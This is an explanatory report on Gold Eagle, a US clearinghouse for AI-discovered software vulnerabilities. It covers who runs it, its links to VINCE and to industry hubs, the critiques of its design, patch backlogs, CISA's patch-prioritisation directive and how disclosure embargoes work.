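The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The agencies may still have formed it on time, because the official press release, White House (2026), says that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. The release gives no figures for this work.

The Treasury manages the clearinghouse with contributions from CISA, its parent the Department of Homeland Security, and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* noted that the White House had not named the agency responsible for running it day to day. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managing it together.

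The NSA's role is the least clear. The order required the treasury secretary to consult the NSA's director, but the press release mentions only the Department of War, which includes the NSA. This does not settle whether NSA staff can read incoming reports, which matters to anyone deciding whether to submit an unpatched flaw.

Most of what outsiders know about the clearinghouse's work comes from a launch-day press call with Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and a senior White House official who spoke anonymously. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes the unnamed official as saying that a team of government and industry engineers would "triage, prioritize, and fix" the flaws. The official also said that the administrators were still creating a system to distribute vulnerabilities to the people who needed them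 without leaks. At launch, Gold Eagle could therefore receive reports but did not yet have its intended system for sending them out.

The same official said that Gold Eagle would use closed AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws. Reports differ about its open-source partners. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports Cairncross as saying that developers of open-source AI models were taking part. It lists Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Reflection as American firms that offer such models. The press release, The Record and Cybersecurity Dive refer to open-source software instead. Reuters probably misunderstood him, and its three examples are not evidence that those companies joined.

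### VINCE and the new software

Reports reach the clearinghouse through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) developed it to help finders and suppliers coordinate disclosure, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*. CERT/CC is a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation.

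VINCE is older than Gold Eagle, although CyberScoop described it as a new platform. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* shows that CISA was already directing people to VINCE for ordinary reports. CyberScoop and The Record both spelled the short name "VINTS", perhaps because their reporters heard it on the call.

CISA described the new part in a fact sheet on 14 August, which Cybersecurity Dive quoted that month. It calls Gold Eagle a software capability for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" at scale. That means the software takes in large numbers of reports, checks whether the flaws are real and merges reports of the same flaw. According to ExecutiveGov, reports that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE.

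The *Vulnerability Reporting Form* on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) website shows why large batches need separate software. The form accepts several flaws in one submission if they affect the same product, but it limits their description to 20,000 characters. If OpenAI had used it to report its 948 Linux flaws together, it would have had about 21 characters for each. The form also accepts one file of up to 10 megabytes, which could hold far more detail, but somebody would still have to work through it.

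Gold Eagle leaves the ordinary disclosure programme in place. Wiley Rein quotes CISA's guidance to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional vulnerability disclosure. The firm adds that companies should report attacks on their systems through the existing incident channels. The guidance seems clear enough for a researcher who finds one flaw by hand or a company whose model finds 500, but it is less helpful to someone like Otto, the reporter who found a single WordPress flaw with two free AI models.

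Officials have also given different accounts of how the two systems fit together. At the launch, Cairncross said that the Carnegie Mellon platform would be the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse. In an August release quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, CISA called Gold Eagle an additional source of reports for VINCE. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in reports "at AI scale" and use AI to rank them for CERT/CC. Most likely, Gold Eagle's software filters the large batches and VINCE holds the cases that people work on, but CISA's published descriptions do not confirm this.

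The arrangement may have changed again in the autumn. According to a notice on CERT/CC's form, CISA would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require all reports to CISA to go through it after 17 November. CISA had wanted its own platform since before Mythos. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026) traces the paperwork for a CISA disclosure platform, probably the same one, back to October 2024. Finders can still use the old VINCE to reach CERT/CC. If CISA kept to its timetable, its cases have now moved off the Carnegie Mellon platform that officials presented as the core of Gold Eagle. The notice does not mention Gold Eagle, so it is unclear whether the clearinghouse's reports moved too.

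CISA's description of the software covers only part of section 2(d). Checking reports and removing duplicates help with validation, but not with choosing which code a company should scan or getting patches to hospitals. Wiley Rein says Gold Eagle's functions include delivering validated findings to suppliers and operators faster, but doesn't explain how delivery works. The main public evidence about repairs is still the unnamed official's remark about a team of engineers.

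### The record up to December 2026

The government has not published a list of Gold Eagle's members. Anthropic agreed in June to join, according to The Next Web, and is the only AI company known to have done so. The press release refers to "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies but does not identify any.

There is also no known public count of the reports Gold Eagle has received, the flaws it has confirmed or the patches that followed. The latest official mention of it seems to be a White House statement of 25 November. A wire story about the statement, EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, describes Gold Eagle as coordinating the search for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and expanding companies' access to advanced models, but reports no results.

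Access to models is closer to CISA's separate duties under section 2(c) than to the duties in section 2(d), which do not include it. If Gold Eagle now helps decide who gets an advanced model, the missing member list matters more than it did in July, when officials described a system for handling reports.

The size of Gold Eagle's staff is also unknown. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that CISA had added more than 200 people by late November and expected to add over 400 more. Even so, figures from a congressional hearing that month showed that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Neither set of figures shows how many people work on the clearinghouse. Trump has also fired Cairncross, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*, and nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer,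 to replace him.

Companies deciding whether to take part have little information about their legal protections. Wiley Rein advised them to ask their lawyers which protections would apply and suggested that contracts or new government policies might fill the gaps, but it did not cite any published terms. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that the lack of detail about protections could make companies hesitate to report flaws, particularly unpatched ones. A lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank's submissions could expose it to regulators or lawsuits.

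The missing results do not show that Gold Eagle has failed, since it may have handled thousands of reports. There are good reasons to keep the details of unpatched flaws private, but totals would be much less sensitive, and Anthropic and Britain's GC3 both published them for their own searches. Comparable figures from the Treasury would let outsiders judge whether Gold Eagle is doing more than CISA's ordinary programme already did.

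### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Three industry projects began in roughly the month before Gold Eagle. According to Katie Moussouris in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena orchestrates findings and Lightwell "sells the fix". Moussouris runs the consultancy and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities.

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and other open-source projects, runs Akrites with backing from Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that Akrites helps the open-source community find and deal with vulnerabilities. This is very close to the work of Gold Eagle, which the White House said would also concentrate on open-source software. Both would act as intermediaries between whoever finds a vulnerability and the software's maintainers.

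Athena is also for open-source software, but a company, Chainguard, leads it. Chainguard sells open-source security products, and its partners in Athena include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. These companies use a lot of open-source code and can afford to scan it with AI, so Athena probably overlaps with Gold Eagle most in sorting the vulnerabilities that such companies find.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, a commercial service that overlaps with the last part of section 2(d), getting fixes to users. Customers' fees can pay the engineers who prepare the fixes, but a rural hospital that cannot afford the service will need to get its patches elsewhere. A public clearinghouse could be more useful to that hospital than to Lightwell's customers.

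Some companies belong to several of these groups. JPMorgan, for example, is a member of both Athena and Project Glasswing. If it used Mythos to find a flaw in an open-source program, it could tell the maintainer, Athena, Akrites or the federal clearinghouse. If it told only one of them, the others might spend time on a flaw that somebody was already fixing, but telling all four would produce the duplicate reports that the hubs exist to remove, unless the hubs compared their lists.

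Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that it was unclear how Gold Eagle would work with the industry projects. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he and other organisers hoped to cooperate with the clearinghouse and with one another. He expected there to be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every vulnerability. Agreeing on that flowchart could help maintainers more than adding another hub, since even well-run hubs will send duplicate reports if each contacts the maintainer separately.

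### Why it can coordinate only its own participants

A clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only if it knows who plans to scan what, and it relies on organisations to volunteer that information. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent." A student in Berlin or a security firm in Seoul who has never dealt with Gold Eagle can search the same code as a participant on the same day and report any flaw straight to the maintainer.

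The clearinghouse can prevent two teams from duplicating a scan only if both are members, so partial membership helps less than one might expect. Suppose that ten teams want to scan the same program and four of them belong to Gold Eagle. Of the 45 pairs of teams that could duplicate each other's work, only six consist of two members. If eight teams belonged, that number would rise to 28, so doubling the membership would increase the number of preventable overlaps almost fivefold.

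More than one finder discovered the NGINX flaw and some of OpenAI's Linux flaws, which supports Moussouris's argument. It is not public whether any of them had told Gold Eagle what they were scanning. But finders are not obliged to join Gold Eagle, and often have no connection to the US government, so they will keep discovering the same flaws as one another.

Some duplicate scanning is also useful. About two-thirds of the flaws OpenAI found in Linux were apparently not under public discussion, although the kernel is among the most closely studied programs in the world. If a clearinghouse had told OpenAI to leave Linux to someone else, those flaws might have stayed hidden for longer. It would be sensible for a clearinghouse to discourage identical scans while encouraging members to use different models and methods on the most important code.

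Moussouris expects a smaller benefit. Members might waste less computing power on the same targets, and government agencies could stop duplicating one another's scans. The second aim is more realistic, because the White House can order agencies to share their plans. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt, was more positive in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. He said duplicate scanning uses up time that analysts could spend fixing flaws. Even a modest reduction would therefore be useful, as long as running the clearinghouse did not take more time than it saved.

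### Should the Treasury be in charge?

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, objects to the Treasury's role because Congress gave CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the administration had hollowed out CISA, ended an important mechanism for collaboration and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He sees no reason to recreate any of this and would instead restaff the agency and rebuild those relationships.

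In 2021, after hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected products, according to CyberScoop. The Treasury has no comparable record with software suppliers. The Log4j case is also evidence against another of Stamos' claims, that the private sector is doing well enough for the government to stay out. Many companies did not know that their products contained the faulty code, and CISA helped find those products.

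Moussouris' objection is about trust. Finders, maintainers and suppliers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and know people at CISA. She said the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". A finder who distrusts the organisation asking for an unpatched flaw can report it elsewhere, so Gold Eagle could receive fewer reports.

The government replies that CISA is involved. The August fact sheet said that CISA was helping to run the clearinghouse, and VINCE remained its main tool for disclosure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his department's role as protecting financial institutions while working with the other agencies. Cybersecurity Dive suggested another reason for the Treasury's role, that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. The Treasury already knew these banks and could quickly arrange a meeting with their chief executives,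 as the April bank meeting showed.

These replies partly answer Moussouris. A researcher who reports through VINCE may deal only with CERT/CC or CISA, and never with the Treasury. They answer Stamos less well, because they do not explain why CISA should help run the clearinghouse instead of leading it. The Treasury's leadership could matter most when officials rank the flaws. A department responsible for banks might prioritize a flaw in payment software over an equally serious one in a water plant. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the government has not published its ranking rules.

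The White House has partly done what Stamos asked by hiring at CISA, but recruitment is slow. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances in September. The best practical argument for giving the Treasury the lead may be that CISA might have struggled to take on a large new programme in July. That argument weakens as CISA recovers, and the administration itself oversaw the cuts that left CISA short of staff.

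### Are there enough analysts?

Moussouris also told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to handle a programme of this size. The site reported that this shortage could leave submissions waiting weeks or months for review. Attackers are much faster; the security company Mandiant said in March that exploits were arriving an average of seven days before patches.

The number of flaws makes her worry plausible. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* cites a forecast that the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities would gain 96,000 entries in 2026. If Gold Eagle received reports of 5% of them, or 4,800, and each took an analyst one working day to check, the work would keep about 21 analysts busy all year, not counting duplicates and false reports.

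Supporters expect software to do much of this work. Ruggiero said that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports before they reached CERT/CC. Lorenc called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated", arguing that organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He has a commercial interest in such tools, but the outside review of Anthropic's open-source scan gives his view some support. In that review, the model's weak point was rating severity, so people would still have to check which flaws to fix first.

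Flaws take longer to repair than to check. Moussouris wrote in July that maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 6%. She also wrote that Anthropic's public dashboard had stayed at 27 fixes since May, so the exact number is uncertain, but both figures are very low. An analyst named Krell told Infosecurity Magazine that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that fixes need. If Gold Eagle only checks and ranks reports, the backlog may move from its own analysts to the maintainers. The engineers whom officials have promised to help with repairs are therefore more important than the software, but officials have published less about them than about any other part of the project.

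Ranking also has limits that more analysts would not remove. CISA has a directive telling federal agencies how to prioritise security updates, and Moussouris argues that at least two of its four criteria depend on the organisation applying them. A flaw in software for scheduling surgery is urgent for a hospital and may be irrelevant to a bank. But the government can supply facts that neither could easily find, such as which flaws foreign spies or criminal gangs are using. Lorenc calls telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". A central ranking would work best as a starting point that each organisation adjusts to its own systems.

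### Was another hub needed?

Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government had built a separate clearinghouse instead of giving more resources to the existing ones. Money and skilled people are scarce, so a new hub may hire analysts who would otherwise have worked at CERT/CC or Akrites. Maintainers and suppliers would also have one more organisation to answer. Moussouris said that if the aim was to reduce duplication, a new organisation whose work overlaps with three others might not help. Collecting unpatched flaws in one more place also creates a tempting target for hackers.

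CISA replied that Gold Eagle supplements the work of companies and volunteers rather than replacing it. The software supports this claim to some extent, because it passes cases to VINCE, which finders and suppliers already use. By building on VINCE, the government did part of what Ringler recommended. His objection applies better to the separate leadership, membership and rules that the government added around the platform.

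Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that the clearinghouse could help small operators, such as local governments, that cannot find or respond to new vulnerabilities on their own. The industry hubs have less reason to serve a town's water plant, which has no engineers to contribute and little money to spend. The government also has intelligence about attackers that it can share through its own channels.

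Lorenc's view of who will use Gold Eagle falls between Ringler's and Costello's. He doubted anyone would see it as the first place to report a flaw, but thought people would turn to it when "something needs national coordination". The Java flaw, with its many suppliers, fits this description. Despite her criticisms, Moussouris said a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well".

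The case for Gold Eagle is therefore strongest for flaws that affect many suppliers at once and for operators the industry hubs do not reach. It is weak for flaws in a single product with a known maintainer, which are far more common, because sending the report through another organization mostly delays the fix.

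## How a report moves from discovery to patch

Before users are safe from a newly found flaw, people have to receive the report, reproduce the flaw, merge duplicate reports and rate the flaw's severity. They must then trace every affected product, notify the suppliers, agree on a date, write the patch, release it and record it publicly. Most of these steps still take people's time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629.

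### The standards

Two international standards cover different halves of the work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, which is how a supplier receives reports from outsiders and tells the public about flaws. According to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, this standard has a section on which parts of a disclosure policy are required, recommended or optional. ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, which is how the supplier investigates a report and repairs the flaw internally. Moussouris, who co-wrote both standards, argues on Luta Security's site that disclosure cannot function without handling. A company that advertises an address for reports but has nobody to investigate them will accumulate reports of flaws it doesn't fix.

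The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes separate guidelines, with example cases, for flaws that affect several suppliers. The newest advice is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which CISA issued on 15 July 2026 with the NSA and cybersecurity bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It tells suppliers to publish a disclosure policy, set up a repair process and use an outside coordinator if they need one.

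Moussouris criticised the five agencies for leaving out ISO/IEC 30111, her standard for handling vulnerabilities. The agencies cite ISO/IEC 29147 and the FIRST guidelines, and they describe the main handling steps in their own words. The omission matters most to a supplier building a process from scratch, because AI has put the greatest strain on handling.

### From a report to a confirmed flaw

Suppose the online shop's missing length check is in a free checkout program that two volunteers maintain and hundreds of shops use. The finder sends the volunteers a summary, the affected version number and a proof of concept, which is an input that demonstrates the flaw (here, the 101-character delivery instruction).

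At intake, the maintainers record the report and reply. CISA and its partners suggest doing so within two or three business days. They also advise suppliers to keep vulnerability reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally reveal them. Intake fails when the finder can't locate the right address or nobody answers. If a maintainer doesn't respond for 30 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

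Next, a reviewer runs the proof of concept on a copy of the program to see whether the flaw is real. Anthropic's six outside security firms do this for many of its findings before the maintainer hears of them. Reviewers often lose time to reports of harmless bugs or of faulty code that an attacker can't reach. Garrity (2026) writes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that when curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, checked five findings from Mythos, three were false, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a vulnerability.

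The firms have had much better results, confirming 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November. Five findings from one program are too few to contradict that rate. But the rate makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

The maintainers must then merge duplicates. Two reports can describe different crashes caused by the same faulty line, so someone has to trace each crash to its cause instead of just comparing the reports' wording. Even a single finder can miss duplicates among its own reports. In *About this dashboard*, Anthropic explains that its count of reported flaws fell between October and November partly because many flaws it had already sent to maintainers turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

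To rate severity, maintainers need to know what an attacker could gain and how easily. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score out of 10. Finders and maintainers often disagree. Among findings rated by both, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually know better than finders how people use their program, though a tired volunteer also has a reason to rate a flaw as less urgent. Anthropic's policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating unless there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

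### Reaching everyone who ships the code

Three companies have copied the checkout program into their own products, and one of them has renamed it. The maintainers, the suppliers or a coordinator must trace these copies, and to do so they need to know what each product contains. Finding and fixing the products affected by the Log4j flaw took months. CISA and its partners also tell developers to search their code for other mistakes of the same kind, since a programmer who forgot one length check may have forgotten several.

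The coordinator then notifies everyone who can write a patch, often through a shared platform such as VINCE. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency, the suppliers and the finder aim to disclose the flaw at the same time. If the coordinator overlooks a company that renamed the program, that company's customers will learn of the flaw on the same day as attackers and have no patch. But notifying too many people makes a leak more likely.

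The finder and suppliers also have to agree on a publication date. Each supplier wants enough time to test its patch, so the slowest one can delay publication for everyone. A coordinator can propose a date and keep everybody informed, but usually cannot force a company to have its patch ready by then, so many finders announce a deadline in advance.

### Patch, release and public record

The volunteer maintainers write the missing line, and the finder checks that it stops the attack. Anthropic includes a draft patch when its tools have produced one, and labels it to show where it came from. A draft saves time only if it is good, so the maintainers still need to understand and test it. It may block the 101-character text but leave another route to the same memory, or it may reject legitimate orders.

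After the release, each company that copied the program must add the new line to its own product, and each shop must install the update. *Reporting Transparency*, a public tracker from Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, shows how little finders know about this stage. On 3 November, it listed 57 closed reports from 2026, but only 11 of them had a date on which a user's device was first known to be protected.

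The last step is to publish an advisory, which tells users what is wrong and what to install. The flaw also receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that a hospital and its supplier can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CISA and its partners warn against silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. Users are then less likely to install the update, because they don't know it fixes a security flaw.

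The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how many distinct findings there are. At least four of the findings Anthropic had published by November had two CVE numbers each. One of them, in the FreeBSD operating system, appears to combine two separate flaws, which may explain the second number. In other cases, maintainers had shipped a fix without publishing an advisory.

### How long finders wait

Anthropic gives suppliers 90 days to release a patch and usually publishes full technical details 45 days after its release. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero also allows 90 days but publishes the details 30 days after the patch. If the checkout program's maintainers release a patch on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77 and Anthropic on about day 92.

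OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable. The company usually waits for the supplier's consent before publishing a flaw, but may publish without it if, for example, the supplier fails to act with reasonable diligence or attackers are already using the flaw.

| | Anthropic | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a patch | 90 days | 90 days | No fixed limit |
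| Possible extension | 14 days, if the supplier is making progress | 14 days, if the patch will be ready by then | Not applicable |
| Full details after a patch | Generally 45 days later | 30 days later | Usually when the supplier agrees |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, plus up to 7 more | 7 days, plus up to 3 more | May publish without consent |

Anthropic's longer wait after a patch helps organisations that are slow to install updates. The benefit shrinks as AI gets better at working out a flaw from its patch. OpenAI's approach suits a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports and could not meet a fixed date for all of them, but it also lets a careless supplier delay for as long as OpenAI allows.

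Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has publicly named the supplier and product within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, along with the date the disclosure deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Google is trying the same policy for Big Sleep, its AI vulnerability finder. Naming the product puts pressure on the supplier but also shows attackers where to look. Anthropic instead publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, which keeps the supplier and product secret until the disclosure period ends.

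A firm deadline seems to work well with suppliers that have paid security teams. In Google Project Zero's 57 closed cases, the median time to a fix was 42 days, and only three took longer than 90. These figures exclude reports that were still open, six of which had passed their deadline. Five of those six concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products. Most of the suppliers were large companies such as Apple and Samsung, so volunteer maintainers would probably take longer.

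### How many AI-found flaws have patches

Of Moussouris' two patch counts, 97 and 27, Anthropic's dashboard shows that 97 was the company's own figure for 22 May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the dashboard's wording to a public mailing list the next day. It listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities across 281 projects, 97 of which had patches to Anthropic's knowledge.

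The source of the 27 is unclear, but it may be Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings that has often shown fewer fixes than the dashboard's summary. In early autumn, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the summary listed 421, so outsiders could not use the ledger to confirm about half of the claimed fixes. He suspected careless record-keeping.

Moussouris also described all 1,596 reported flaws as valid, which the evidence doesn't establish. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them to maintainers without checking them first, at the maintainers' request.

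| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by its models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The total number of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week, and the number patched grew by about 23. If the reports had stopped on 2 November and maintainers had continued at that pace, they would have needed nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws.

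That estimate is pessimistic because some of the 4,458 are false reports or bugs that maintainers will reasonably leave alone, others were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. The drop in the share of reports that maintainers acknowledged, from 91% to 71%, is harder to dismiss. Overload is the most likely reason, since Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

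Anthropic also reported in May that a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average came early in the programme, when maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws. Because the quickest repairs are finished first, it is a poor guide to how long the other 455 will take.

Reports are also delayed inside Anthropic. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many others are real flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. During the delay, other people can find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and a criminal could have found them just as easily.

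The backlog also weakens the 90-day deadline. By 20 August, it had expired for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 967 of the reports would lack a known patch, less any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or merged. Publishing the details of hundreds of unpatched flaws would help attackers. If Anthropic keeps them secret, maintainers will learn that the deadline means little. The policy lets the company extend deadlines in "extenuating circumstances", but it does not cover what happens when most reports miss the deadline.

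Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its code-scanning product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer or negotiate an embargo, and they could assign paid staff to the work.

### How a backlog grows: an illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A large open-source project receives 50 reports a week, of which 30 describe new, real flaws and 20 are duplicates. Its two reviewers can each check 15 reports a week, and its two developers can each fix 10 flaws a week.

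The reviewers get through 30 reports a week in the order they arrive. If 60% of these reports describe new flaws, the reviewers pass 18 to the developers, who fix them all. But finders report 30 new flaws each week, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws rises by 12 a week.

| Change | New flaws confirmed each week | Fixed each week | Unpatched flaws after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 312 |
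| Software removes duplicates before review | 30 | 20 | 260 |
| Two more reviewers | 30 | 20 | 260 |
| One more developer | 18 | 18 | 312 |
| Software removes duplicates, and one more developer | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Removing duplicates helps as much as doubling the number of reviewers, and is probably cheaper. But neither change shortens the backlog by more than a sixth, because the developers can fix only 20 flaws a week. Hiring a third developer doesn't help on its own, because the reviewers don't confirm enough flaws to keep three busy. The project keeps up only if it hires the developer and also either removes duplicates or doubles the number of reviewers.

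In Anthropic's figures, maintainers acknowledge far more reports than they patch, which suggests that many projects have more trouble fixing vulnerabilities than reviewing reports. A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle could help a lot just by sorting reports for projects where reviewers are overwhelmed but developers have time to spare.

### Which patch to install first

Once patches exist, every organisation that uses the software has its own backlog. On 10 June, CISA told US federal civilian agencies how to rank theirs in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, which is an order those agencies must follow. It asks four questions:

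- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control or only partial control?

The answers produce 16 combinations, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in full:

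| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known to be exploited, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not known to be exploited, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known to be exploited, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
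| Known to be exploited, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |

"Investigation" means that the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken into the system, because installing a patch does not remove an intruder. The directive lets agencies postpone many repairs so that they can make the dangerous ones quickly. This is sensible when AI finds so many flaws, most of which attackers may never use. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has noticed an attack, so an agency might leave a flaw until the next major upgrade while a criminal is using it unnoticed.

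According to VulnCheck, agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its providers to adopt matching rules. Private hospitals and banks don't have to comply, though CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation.

Moussouris claims that at least two of these answers depend on the organisation. The directive gives this only limited support, because CISA publishes three of the answers for every flaw with a CVE number, leaving each agency to assess only its own exposure. But differences in exposure are enough to support her conclusion that a hospital and a bank may rightly patch in different orders.

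Suppose a hospital and a bank use the same two programs, one for transferring files and one for booking appointments. Each program has a newly patched flaw that attackers can exploit automatically but are not known to have used. The file-transfer flaw gives attackers total control, and the booking flaw gives them partial control. The hospital lets patients upload documents from home but takes bookings only at its own desks, so under CISA's table it would have three days to install the file-transfer patch and 60 to install the booking patch. The bank transfers files only inside its own network but lets customers book online, so it would have 60 days for the file-transfer patch and 14 for the booking patch, and should install the booking patch first.

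The four questions also leave out what a system is used for. If the hospital's file-transfer server also sends scans to its surgeons, restarting it during an operation could do more immediate harm than the flaw. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, deadlines change if circumstances change, such as when an agency takes a system off the internet. The hospital could likewise close the patients' upload page that afternoon. Under CISA's table, it would then have 60 days instead of three to install the patch, and could wait for a night with no surgery.

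## Keeping unpatched vulnerabilities secret

The shops depend on everyone who knows about the checkout flaw to keep it secret from the day the finder reports it until the patches come out. That group includes the finder, the two volunteers, engineers at three companies and perhaps a coordinator. The embargo limits what they may do with the information and whom they may tell. It relies mostly on trust, because no court can make a published flaw secret again.

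### How an embargo works

The finder or coordinator usually proposes a date and a list of people to tell, then shares the details with those who accept the terms. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* notes that different people need to know at different times. The volunteers hear first, because nobody else can do much until they have written a patch. The three companies can wait until there is a draft patch to adapt, and the shops can wait until release day. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that maintainers set up an embargo list.

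Sometimes an operator has good reason to learn of a vulnerability before a patch exists. For example, a payment company that handles orders for hundreds of shops might be able to block overlong delivery instructions in the meantime. But CERT/CC warns that telling one provider and not another is hard to justify.

Many senders mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels that FIRST (2022) maintains. One label, AMBER, has a stricter version. CISA says this version became official in August 2022 because many people were already adding the restriction themselves.

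| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the checkout flaw |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in that exchange | A call in which the finder demonstrates the exploit |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A draft patch for one company's engineers |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A warning that shops should prepare for an urgent update |
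| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community | Advice to other developers about checking input lengths |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The published advisory |

The labels are not legally binding, as the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) acknowledges. They prevent misunderstandings between honest people. A nondisclosure agreement adds the threat of a lawsuit, but lawyers need time to negotiate one, and many volunteers have no employer to sign for them.

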